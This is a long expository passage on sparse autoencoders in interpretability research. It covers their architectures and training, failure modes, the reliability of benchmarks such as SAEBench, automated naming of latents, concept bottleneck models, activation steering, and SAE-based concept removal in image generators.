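Most current SAEs limit the number of active latents in some other way. Suppose the encoder gives three latents the values 5, 4 and 3 on one token, and 2, 1 and 0.5 on another.

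- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, it keeps 5 and 4 on the first token, and 2 and 1 on the second.
- BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ values per token across a whole batch. With the same $k$, it keeps the four largest of the six values, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the competition, so that the result for one token does not depend on the others.
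- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. It passes on a value above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. If all three thresholds are 1.5, it keeps the same four values here.
- Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, contain several dictionaries of increasing size. The first 1,000 latents might have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 10,000, then all of them, and training adds up the errors. This encourages the early latents to represent general features and leaves the details to later ones.

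According to Barez and colleagues, JumpReLU has produced the best reconstructions at a given sparsity but needs the most tuning, while TopK is the easiest to set up. They add that better reconstruction does not reliably make an SAE more useful for other tasks.

### Training one

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), gives a realistic set of choices. The researchers took activations from the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers. Each activation has 2,304 numbers, and they used 32 times as many latents, or 73,728, so the encoder and decoder together have about 340 million weights.

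1. Run the language model on ordinary web text, in passages of 512 tokens, and collect its activations at the chosen layer.
2. Pass them to the SAE in batches of about 4,000 and update its weights after each batch. The learning rate was 0.0002.
3. Stop after 500 million tokens, or about 122,000 updates.
4. Repeat with different sparsity settings. They used averages of 80 to 320 active latents per token.

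Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Storing 500 million activations at two bytes per number would take about 2.3 terabytes, so the language model often runs alongside the SAE and supplies activations as needed. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) uses the same number of tokens but trains on activations from the larger model Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents.

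Two numbers usually describe the result. L0 is the average number of nonzero latents per activation. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

If the average squared error is 10 for the SAE and 50 for the guess, the explained variance is 0.8. Allowing more active latents generally raises explained variance, so comparing it between two SAEs is not very informative unless their L0 is similar. Korznikov's BatchTopK SAE reached 0.85 at an L0 of 160.

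### An earlier relative in computer vision

Researchers had already used matrix factorisation to find concepts in image classifiers. The best-known example is CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023. It cuts images of one class into crops, records each crop's activation at a late layer, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $A$. It then looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

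$$A \approx UW$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept's direction, and $U$ holds the strength of each concept in each crop. The user interprets a concept by looking at the crops where it is strongest. CRAFT also estimates how much each concept affects the class score. If a concept mixes several things, CRAFT can split it by factorising activations from an earlier layer.

Because the factorisation allows no negative values, concepts can add up but not cancel, which makes them easier to interpret as parts of an image. Barez and colleagues note that the factorisation is also unique under some conditions. However, it doesn't directly encourage sparsity, and it takes a lot of computation for large dictionaries. It also requires non-negative activations, which image networks with ReLUs have but a transformer's residual stream does not. A variant called semi-NMF allows negative entries in the directions,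 and in small tests its features were about as good as those from SAEs. For a notebook exercise on one class of images, factorisation is probably easier to start with, because it needs a few hundred crops instead of millions of activations.

### How a dictionary can go wrong

Some latents never activate and are called dead. If a latent's starting direction is far from any common activation, it stays at zero and receives no gradient, so it never improves. Barez and colleagues report that 10–50% of the latents in a poorly tuned SAE can be dead. One remedy is to restart dead latents from activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. Only about 0.1% of Korznikov's latents were dead, so good settings can nearly eliminate the problem.

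Larger dictionaries tend to split features. A small SAE may have a single latent that covers all senses of "bank", which a larger one replaces with separate latents for investment banks and river banks. That split is helpful, but the larger SAE may instead learn a latent that responds to the token "bank" in any context. Because the number of latents for a concept depends partly on dictionary size, it is a poor guide to how finely the model divides the concept.

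Absorption is harder to notice because it leaves gaps in a latent that otherwise looks reliable. In one example, a latent for words that start with S doesn't activate on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" activates instead. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0), the rest of the meaning of "short" has the direction (0, 1), and the word's activation is (1, 1). Two separate latents reconstruct it with strengths of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent along (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs it equally well with a strength of 1.41, so both the penalty and L0 are lower. Someone who used the S latent to count words that start with S would miss "short". They could find the mistake by comparing the latent with a linear probe for the same concept, but not by looking at the words that activate it.

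Finally, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different dictionaries. One run might produce a single latent for the days of the week, while another produces separate latents for weekdays and weekends. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites an experiment in which only about 30% of features appeared in both runs. Common and clear features tend to be more stable than rare ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". A discovery based on one latent from one run may therefore reflect that run more than the model, and training a second SAE is a good way to check.

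### SAEBench

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. The standard collection is SAEBench. Three of its tests matter most here:

- The interpretability test has one language model describe a latent from passages that activate it. A second model uses the description to predict which other passages will. When half the passages activate the latent, guessing scores 0.5.
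- Sparse probing picks the one or few latents that best separate examples of a concept, such as texts in French, from other texts. It then measures how accurately a simple classifier can identify the concept from those latents alone. Guessing again scores 0.5.
- Causal editing, from a benchmark called RAVEL, replaces some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving other facts alone.

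Chanin evaluated the tests used to compare SAEs, partly by running each test five times on the same SAE. With a single latent, the usual version of sparse probing varied so much that a difference below 0.035 between two SAEs could be noise. A newer version, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, could detect differences of 0.004.

Another method used artificial activations with known features, from *SynthSAEBench* by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026). Sparse probing scores rose with the quality of the dictionary but approached their maximum too early. When probes used 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, even though the average match between its directions and the true features was only 0.56 to 0.79.

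Two other SAEBench measures did much worse. Spurious correlation removal deletes the latents linked to a misleading cue and measures how much less a biased classifier then relies on that cue. A perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on this measure. Targeted probe perturbation deletes latents linked to one category and checks whether classifiers for other categories still work. At some settings, scores on both measures fell as training went on. Chanin recommends avoiding both measures.

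Even the better measures are often unreliable for detecting small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs. On several of the others, a different design scored best for each random seed. A small improvement on SAEBench from a single training run is therefore weak evidence that a new design is better.

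### Dictionaries with random parts

In a paper first posted in February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether a dictionary that had learned little or nothing would score much worse. The randomisation tests for saliency maps rely on the same reasoning.

The first experiment used artificial data. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU each explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, where a few features were common and most were rare, both explained 71% of the variance. BatchTopK recovered 297 features (9%) and JumpReLU recovered 225 (7%), nearly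 all of them among the most common.

Three of the four architectures recovered only 7–9% in this version, while TopK recovered more. TopK also did best on *SynthSAEBench*, where features are correlated and form hierarchies. With $k = 100$, the average true feature had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with its closest TopK latent, compared with 0.38 to 0.50 for the other three architectures.

These results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong directions. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens in language models, because the artificial task is unusually hard. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 produce interference of about $0.1\sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$. Even with the true directions, a simple dot product would then give about 40 inactive features a reading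 above 1, twice the number that are really active. With 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, the interference would be only about 0.26. But nobody knows how many features are active in a real model or whether their directions are spread out like random ones.

For real activations, the researchers trained three restricted versions of each SAE. In the frozen-decoder version, the directions stay random, and training determines only when each one is used. In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that determine which latents respond to an input stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder are trained. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The researchers got the idea for this last version from an ordinary training run, in which explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training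 while most directions had hardly changed.

The headline comparison is that restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, each of these figures comes from whichever restricted version did best on that test. The full results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, are more mixed:

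| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing and nearly matched it on interpretability, but did worse on probing. The frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on probing but did much worse on editing. The frozen encoder did worse than the trained SAE on every measure, although roughly 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

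### What the comparison shows

The experiment shows that a good score on these tests doesn't establish that an SAE has found the model's features. Latents close to random directions can have convincing descriptions, and with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not of SAEs in general. They are right, because a test that can't distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones can't show that the trained ones are bad.

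Training does make a difference. In 30 statistical comparisons across two language models, the trained SAE was significantly better than the restricted ones on explained variance in all 30, on one-latent probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With only three training runs per SAE, some real differences probably went undetected. The gap of 0.03 on probing is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin considers reliable when comparing two single runs.

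A useless SAE can score about 0.5 on editing, because an edit that changes nothing gets no credit for altering the intended fact but full credit for leaving the others alone. One SAE with a frozen decoder on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. The frozen decoder's 0.55 in the table is therefore close to failure, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is a real success. In the other two settings, Llama-3-8B and a later layer of Gemma, even the trained SAEs scored below 0.54, so the test could hardly distinguish them from useless ones.

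Only the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing, and its directions are less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is essentially no chance that any of its directions could move far enough to match a given feature exactly. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong match. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31, lowered the editing score only to 0.68. Small adjustments are therefore enough for a fairly good score, but the SAE may be learning something about the model through those adjustments.

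The frozen versions also use activations from a trained language model, whose structure may make even random directions partly interpretable. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) removes that structure by randomising the language model. In many settings, SAEs scored about as well on reconstruction and interpretability with the random models as with the trained ones. This is probably because a random network still gives different words different activations, so an SAE can find latents for particular words. The paper recommends measuring how abstract the latents are, as well as how easy they are to describe.

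### Trained dictionaries against random ones

Later studies have used random dictionaries as a control, and trained dictionaries did better on some measures. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the frozen-decoder test to two models that describe each pixel of a map of the Earth with a vector. For one model, the frozen decoder with 16 active latents explained 78% of the variance, more than the 70% explained by 16 principal components, the standard way to summarise data with a few fixed directions. The trained SAEs did better still. For the other model, they explained 91.6% of the variance, compared with 53% for the frozen decoder. These results confirm Korznikov's finding that training improves reconstruction, but they don't show that the directions are meaningful.

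*SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predictions about clinical trials, comes closer to answering that question. For each of many attributes of a trial, it picked the best latent on half of the trials and tested it on the other half, using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. Trained latents averaged 0.40, random directions 0.22 and single neurons 0.14. The best trained latent scored above 0.5 for 58 attributes, compared with 19 for the best random direction. Choosing and testing on separate trials guards against lucky matches, so this is good evidence that training produces latents closer to human concepts.

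The SAE's advantage over random directions mostly disappeared when a classifier used many latents together to predict an outcome. The SAE was 1.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether a trial would be completed, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 4.9. Random directions preserve much of the information in an activation, so a classifier that can combine them may predict almost as well as one using SAE latents. Testing single latents is therefore a better way to tell whether an SAE has separated the concepts.

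Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE also train all three restricted versions and report the gap on each measure. Other SAEs could show larger gaps than the ones they found. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, an encoder that scores latents by cosine similarity, and so ignores the length of the activation, raised one-latent probing accuracy on Qwen3-8B from 0.67 to 0.81. Explained variance and interpretability stayed about the same. Training the same encoder with a frozen decoder would show how much of that gain depends on the learned directions.

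## Giving discovered features names

The latents in a trained sparse autoencoder are identified only by number. Latent 4,217, for example, has a fixed direction and an activation strength that varies with the input, but someone still has to work out what it responds to.

### Reading the strongest examples

The simplest way to name a latent is to run the model on a large dataset, sort the inputs by how strongly they activate the latent, and read the top ten or twenty for a common theme. Researchers named single neurons this way before SAEs existed, and *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how it can mislead. The paper compared one last-layer neuron's top sentences from several text collections, and each list on its own suggested a clear but different meaning. The top Quora questions were about what songs mean, the top Wikipedia sentences began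 with dates, and the top sentences from novels described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the lists of ten sentences that most activated a BERT neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of ten sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the lists for random directions. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a theme. The theme changes between datasets because each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The study didn't test SAEs, whose latents should be cleaner than neurons. Still, a convincing theme is weak evidence that the model uses a direction, and it is worth checking whether the theme holds in a second dataset.

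Even within one dataset, the examples that activate a feature most strongly are also not typical of everything that activates it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent whose top examples are about buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects. Examples from its whole range of activation strengths also include "buff" and the television character Buffy. When used to predict whether a new passage would activate the latent, a description based on the top examples was right 74% of the time, and one based on the whole range was right 93% of the time.

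The result was the opposite for another latent. Its top examples were clearly about food, and a description based on them was right 89% of the time. The description based on the wider sample vaguely mentioned prepositions and articles and was right 54% of the time, little better than guessing. Wider samples gave better scores on average, but it makes sense to read the top examples too.

### Discover-then-Name

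Reading 20 images for each of 8,192 latents would mean looking at more than 160,000 images. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, automate the naming for CLIP, the image-and-text model that also supplies labels for label-free bottlenecks:

1. Train an SAE on CLIP's image vectors. The main version used vectors of 1,024 numbers from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, and had 8,192 latents.
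2. Compute CLIP's text vector for each of the 20,000 most common English words. Name each latent after the word whose vector is closest to the latent's direction.
3. For each classification task, train a linear classifier on the latents' strengths, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero.

If $p_c$ is the direction of latent $c$ and $T(v)$ is the text vector of word $v$, the name is

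$$s_c = \arg\max_{v}\ \cos\bigl(p_c, T(v)\bigr)$$

This can work because CLIP is trained to give images and their captions similar embeddings, so a direction that represents stripes in images should point roughly towards the embedding of the word "striped". The naming step takes one matrix multiplication. In *Beyond Input Attribution*, Pastor, Poeta and colleagues use the method as the first mechanistic exercise in their hands-on tutorial.

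The table gives classification accuracy with the same CLIP ResNet-50 network throughout.

| Model | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no concepts | 73.3% | 53.4% | 88.7% | 70.3% |
| Label-free CBM | 67.5% | 49.0% | 86.4% | 65.1% |
| Discover-then-Name | 72.9% | 53.5% | 87.6% | 67.5% |

The same latents serve all four tasks, whereas the label-free model needs a new concept list for each. But these accuracies provide no evidence about whether the names are correct, because the classifier uses only the latents' strengths. Shuffling the names among the latents would leave every accuracy unchanged.

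To test the names, Rao et al. asked colleagues to rate 15 latents and 9 of CLIP's own neurons, and received 22 responses. People found the latents' top images more consistent and their names more accurate than the neurons'. Consistency fell as the similarity between a latent's direction and its assigned word fell, so low similarity is a useful warning sign. In a second test, on photographs of scenes with 102 labelled attributes, the SAE's named latents were worse at detecting these known attributes than simply comparing each image with each attribute's name in CLIP. The overlap between predicted and true attributes was 18.3% for the latents and 22.0% for the direct comparison.

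The errors fall into a few types. The vocabulary may lack the right word. For example, two latents for different kinds of bridge got the same name until "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" were added to the vocabulary. Removing "bridge" changed the names to "prague" and "lisbon". A latent may also respond to things that merely accompany the object it is named after, as when the latent named "plane" was active for an airport terminal. Finally, the method always picks the closest word, so it names even latents that have no consistent meaning.

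The most useful evidence comes from an experiment in which Rao and colleagues used the names of latents to repair a classifier. They trained it to separate land birds from water birds, using photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds always appeared on water. The classifier used five latents per class, with names such as "sparrow", "gull", "forest" and "beach". Going by the names alone, the researchers kept the bird latents and removed the rest. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3% on water birds photographed on land, and from 71.3% to 86.6% on land birds photographed over water. The names were accurate enough for this repair, but there were only ten of them and the researchers already knew what the problem was.

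### Asking another model for a description

Most models have no matching text encoder, so for language models the usual approach is to have another language model read the examples. Bills and colleagues introduced this in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2. Paulo and colleagues built a cheaper version for SAE latents:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active.
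2. Show an explainer model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Give a scorer model the description and some new passages, and ask it to predict the latent's behaviour. The score measures how well the predictions match.

The last step, scoring the description, has three common forms. In simulation, the scorer predicts the latent's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. In detection, it decides whether each passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the description.

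For latents from Gemma 2 9B, the median description scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions. Fuzzing scores correlated best with human ratings (0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports similar medians. It also reports an average recall of 0.64, so the descriptions missed more than a third of the cases in which a latent was active.

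### How a vague label scores well

SAEBench's interpretability test is a form of detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the score as the share of held-out passages for which the scorer correctly predicts whether the latent is active. Korznikov's partly random dictionaries nearly matched trained ones on this test.

Suppose a latent is active only on passages about chess. The test has four passages about chess, one of which mentions castling, and four that are not about chess. The scorer applies each label perfectly. In the table, a near miss is a passage about another game or sport.

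| Label | Four random passages | Two random, two near misses | Four near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chess" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Games and sports" | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "Castling" | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

When the inactive passages are chosen at random, the vague label scores the same as the correct one, and a larger test would hardly help. If one passage in 1,000 is about chess and 50 in 1,000 are about games or sports, including chess, then a random inactive passage fits the vague label only 4.9% of the time. The label's expected score is therefore $(1 + 0.951)/2 \approx 0.98$, even though only one in 50 of the passages that fit it activates the latent.

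Paulo and colleagues found a label of this kind, which began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the marked words in active passages were verbs such as "is". It scored 0.43 on detection, because such verbs occur in almost any passage, a problem that the fuzzing score alone would not have shown.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures by randomly removing half of a correct concept's labels, which makes the concept too specific, or adding extra ones, which makes it too general. A good measure should give the altered concept a lower score. Only five measures passed both tests, and accuracy was not one of them. Intersection over union passed. It divides the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the unit by the number that do either. Over all 1,000 passages, "chess" scores 1 and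 "games and sports" scores 1/50. The drawback is that a latent this rare requires thousands of passages for a reliable estimate.

An option that takes fewer resources is to choose harder inactive passages. In *From Input to Output* (2026), a language model writes prompts that are close in meaning to the label but should not activate the latent. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) instead scores labels by the harmonic mean of the share of active passages accepted and the share of inactive ones rejected. A label that fits everything then scores 0 instead of 0.5, but "games and sports" still scores 1 against four random passages. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the reverse test, which generates new inputs from the label and checks whether they activate the latent. Most inputs generated from "games and sports" would probably be about football or tennis and would not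 activate the latent.

### Scores without the label

A high score may not require the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents and their descriptions. The software marked an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive passages and 1.9 in active ones. A rule that only counts marks reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

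Chen helped the rule by giving it the number of marks in the inactive passages, but a version without that information still scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models. Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and the one model retested without the cue scored about the same. So a score of 0.84 doesn't by itself show that a description is good. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the description.

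Shuffling the descriptions is an equally useful control. On passages without these cues, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.331 when it used the right descriptions and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones, so the descriptions carried information.

Scores also depend on choices unrelated to the latent. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the random sample of passages, the explainer model and the wording of the description. Together these choices affected scores more than the design of the SAE did. Scores for individual latents were unstable, though average scores were fairly stable. On most of the measures, the ten best latents in one random sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Anyone who picks a latent for its high score should therefore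 score it again on a fresh sample.

### Building a bottleneck from discovered features

In Discover-then-Name, a wrong name costs no accuracy, so training can't correct it. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, treat each name as a hypothesis and train a new concept layer to match it. Their mechanistic CBM (M-CBM), published in March 2026, starts with an ordinary image classifier:

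1. Train an SAE on the classifier's activations and discard latents that are almost never active.
2. Show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate a latent, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't, and ask for a name. Half of the inactive images closely resemble the active ones, which discourages vague names. Class names are not allowed.
3. Merge near-duplicate names, then have GPT-4.1 judge whether each concept is present in about 1,000 images.
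4. Train a concept layer on these labels, and a sparse linear classifier on the concept scores.

To compare bottlenecks fairly, the researchers fix the number of contributing concepts (NCC). This is the smallest number of concepts that supply 95% of the total size of the contributions to a class score, averaged over images and classes. If the contributions are 4, 2, −1, 0.2 and 0.1, their sizes add up to 7.3. The largest three add up to 7, which is 96%, so the count is 3. At an average of five, the accuracies were:

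| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM | 69.1% | 64.6% | not run |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

VLG-CBM and the label-free model use concepts that a language model proposed in advance. In VLG-CBM, an object detector labels the images. For skin lesions, the proposed concepts included "warm to the touch", which a photograph can't show. M-CBM's concepts come from what the classifier already represents, so they should be easier to learn. Its explanations also read better. For a great grey shrike, M-CBM's main concept was "black mask across eyes", while Discover-then-Name gave "colors" and "kramer" and misidentified the species.

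M-CBM clearly performs best here, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of discovering concepts. Discover-then-Name had to use CLIP's features instead of those of a classifier trained for the task. VLG-CBM's labels came from a different model, possibly weaker than GPT-4.1. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, M-CBM's accuracy fell to 71.4% on birds, 67.3% on skin lesions and 56.8% on ImageNet, which is below the label-free model's accuracy. A cleaner test would have GPT-4.1 label the images for a concept list written in advance.

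Even GPT-4.1's labels agreed with human labels of bird attributes only 69% of the time, though the human labels are also unreliable. Judging images one at a time instead of in grids of 25 raised agreement to 74%, but would have raised the cost of labeling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

The researchers also replaced the bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza" and had GPT-4.1 label the images again. The real concepts gave better accuracy when about three to five contributed to a prediction. With ten or more, the random phrases did about as well, which is a sign of leakage. A user who wants the names to explain the prediction should therefore keep the number of contributing concepts small, even if that lowers accuracy somewhat.

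## Using discovered features to change or detect behaviour

The name of a latent is a guess based on the inputs that activate it. If the name is right and the model uses the latent's direction, changing the latent should change the output in a way that matches the name. Researchers change latents to test their names and for practical purposes, such as stopping an image generator from drawing certain things.

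### Steering as arithmetic

The simplest kind of steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activation $h$ at one layer, usually at every token, and then lets the rest of the network run as normal:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The direction can be a difference of means, the weights of a linear probe or the decoder direction of an SAE latent. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength.

With an SAE, one can instead change a latent's strength and decode the result. The reconstruction $\hat h(z)$ is never perfect, so one first records the error, $e = h - \hat h(z)$. To clamp latent $f$, one replaces its strength $z_f$ with a chosen value $\alpha$, decodes the new list $z'$ and adds the error back:

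$$h' = \hat h(z') + e = h + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is the latent's direction. The second step works because the decoder is linear, so everything except latent $f$ cancels. Clamping therefore still adds a multiple of $d_f$, but the multiple depends on how active the latent already was. Multiplying the strength by $m$ adds $(m-1)z_f d_f$, which is zero where the latent is inactive, so rescaling can suppress a concept but can't introduce one.

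Suppose $h = (4, 2)$. A latent for baseball has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 3, and another has direction (0.8, −0.6) and strength 2. The reconstruction is (3.4, 1.2), so the error is (0.6, 0.8).

| Change to the baseball latent | New strength | New activation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | (4, 2) | 4.5 |
| Set to zero | 0 | (2.2, −0.4) | 2.2 |
| Multiply by −1 | −3 | (0.4, −2.8) | 2.8 |
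| Clamp to 10 | 10 | (8.2, 7.6) | 11.2 |

Setting the latent to zero doesn't remove baseball completely. The dot product of (2.2, −0.4) with the baseball direction is still 1, because the SAE underestimated the latent and the error contains the rest. Leaving out the error would remove this remainder, but would also discard anything else the SAE failed to reconstruct.

Clamping to 10 makes the activation 2.5 times as long as before. The later layers may never have received anything like it in training, so strong steering tends to damage the output in general. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in Gemma 2 language models. With every steering method they tested, increasing the strength made the model follow its instructions less well. At the earlier layers, it made the concept appear more clearly at first and then less clearly. The best strength is a compromise,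 and one usually has to search for it separately for each concept.

### Removing a concept from an image generator

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) used SAE latents to stop the image generator Stable Diffusion from producing chosen objects or artistic styles. Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, guided by a text prompt. Its cross-attention blocks bring information from the prompt into the image. Cywiński and Deja disabled these blocks one at a time to decide where to attach the SAEs. One block mattered most for objects and the block after it mattered most for style, so they trained a separate SAE on the output of each.

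A block outputs a 16 × 16 grid of vectors, one for each image patch. The SAEs treat every vector as a separate example, regardless of its position or denoising step. Each SAE has 20,480 latents, of which about 32 are active per patch, and explains 80–82% of the variance.

To find the latents for a concept $c$, the method compares images with the concept, $D_c$, and images without it, $D_{\neg c}$. If $\mu_i(D)$ is the average strength of latent $i$ on a set $D$, its score is

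$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_c)} - \frac{\mu_i(D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_{\neg c})}$$

Each fraction is the latent's share of all activity. Suppose the latents' average strengths add up to 20 on the cat images and also on the other images. A whisker latent that averages 2 on cat images and 0.1 on the others scores $0.1 - 0.005 = 0.095$. A fur latent that averages 4 on cat images and 3.8 on the others scores only $0.2 - 0.19 = 0.01$, because it is nearly as active on the other images. The method computes the scores separately for each denoising step, since different latents matter early and late in denoising.

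While the model generates an image, the method changes the highest-scoring latents wherever their strength is above their average on a validation set $D$ of images with and without the concept:

$$z_i' = \gamma_c\,\mu_i(D_c)\,z_i \qquad \text{if } z_i > \mu_i(D)$$

Because the multiplier $\gamma_c$ is negative, it reverses the latent instead of just switching it off. For cats, Cywiński and Deja changed one latent with a multiplier of −15. If that latent's average on cat images is 0.5, a strength of 1 becomes −15 × 0.5 × 1 = −7.5. For styles, one latent and a multiplier of −1 were enough. Objects needed between 1 and 30 latents and multipliers from −5 to −30, tuned separately for each object.

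### Results and side effects

The UnlearnCanvas benchmark covers 50 styles and 20 objects. Image classifiers measure how often the unwanted concept is no longer recognisable and how often the other concepts are still recognisable. The table compares SAeUron with two methods that change the generator's weights.

| | SAeUron | SalUn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removing a style:** style gone | 95.8% | 86.3% | 98.6% |
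| Other styles intact | 99.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Objects intact | 99.4% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| **Removing an object:** object gone | 78.8% | 86.9% | 92.2% |
| Other objects intact | 95.5% | 96.4% | 55.8% |
| Styles intact | 95.6% | 99.6% | 44.2% |

SAeUron removes styles very well, and can remove 49 of the 50 at once while leaving the last one largely intact. It is worse than SalUn at removing objects on all three measures. An SAE trained on half the styles removed those styles 99.8% of the time but removed styles it was not trained on 51% of the time, so SAeUron's success depends heavily on the training images.

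Removing one concept can also damage similar ones, as when removing dogs made pictures of cats noticeably worse. Cywiński and Deja traced the problem to a latent that the method had selected for both animals in the first ten denoising steps, and which seemed to help generate their heads. Being able to find such an explanation is an advantage of working with latents, because changing the weights directly doesn't provide one.

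Cywiński and Deja's method reduced detections of exposed body parts from 743 to 18 across 4,703 prompts, but it hardly worked on abstract categories such as hate and harassment. On a broader test of inappropriate content, 44.6% of images were still inappropriate with the method, compared with 46.9% without it. They suggest that their latents represent visible parts, such as ears and whiskers, and harassment may have no such part.

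### Image damage that the benchmark doesn't count

The benchmark counts an object as removed when the classifier no longer recognises it, so a ruined picture counts as a success. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to look for visual artifacts. The model found them in 2% of ordinary images and in 57% of those generated while SAeUron was removing an object, with a figure of 98% for birds. With a typical multiplier, about half of the changed activations had lengths outside the normal range, the same problem as in the baseball example.

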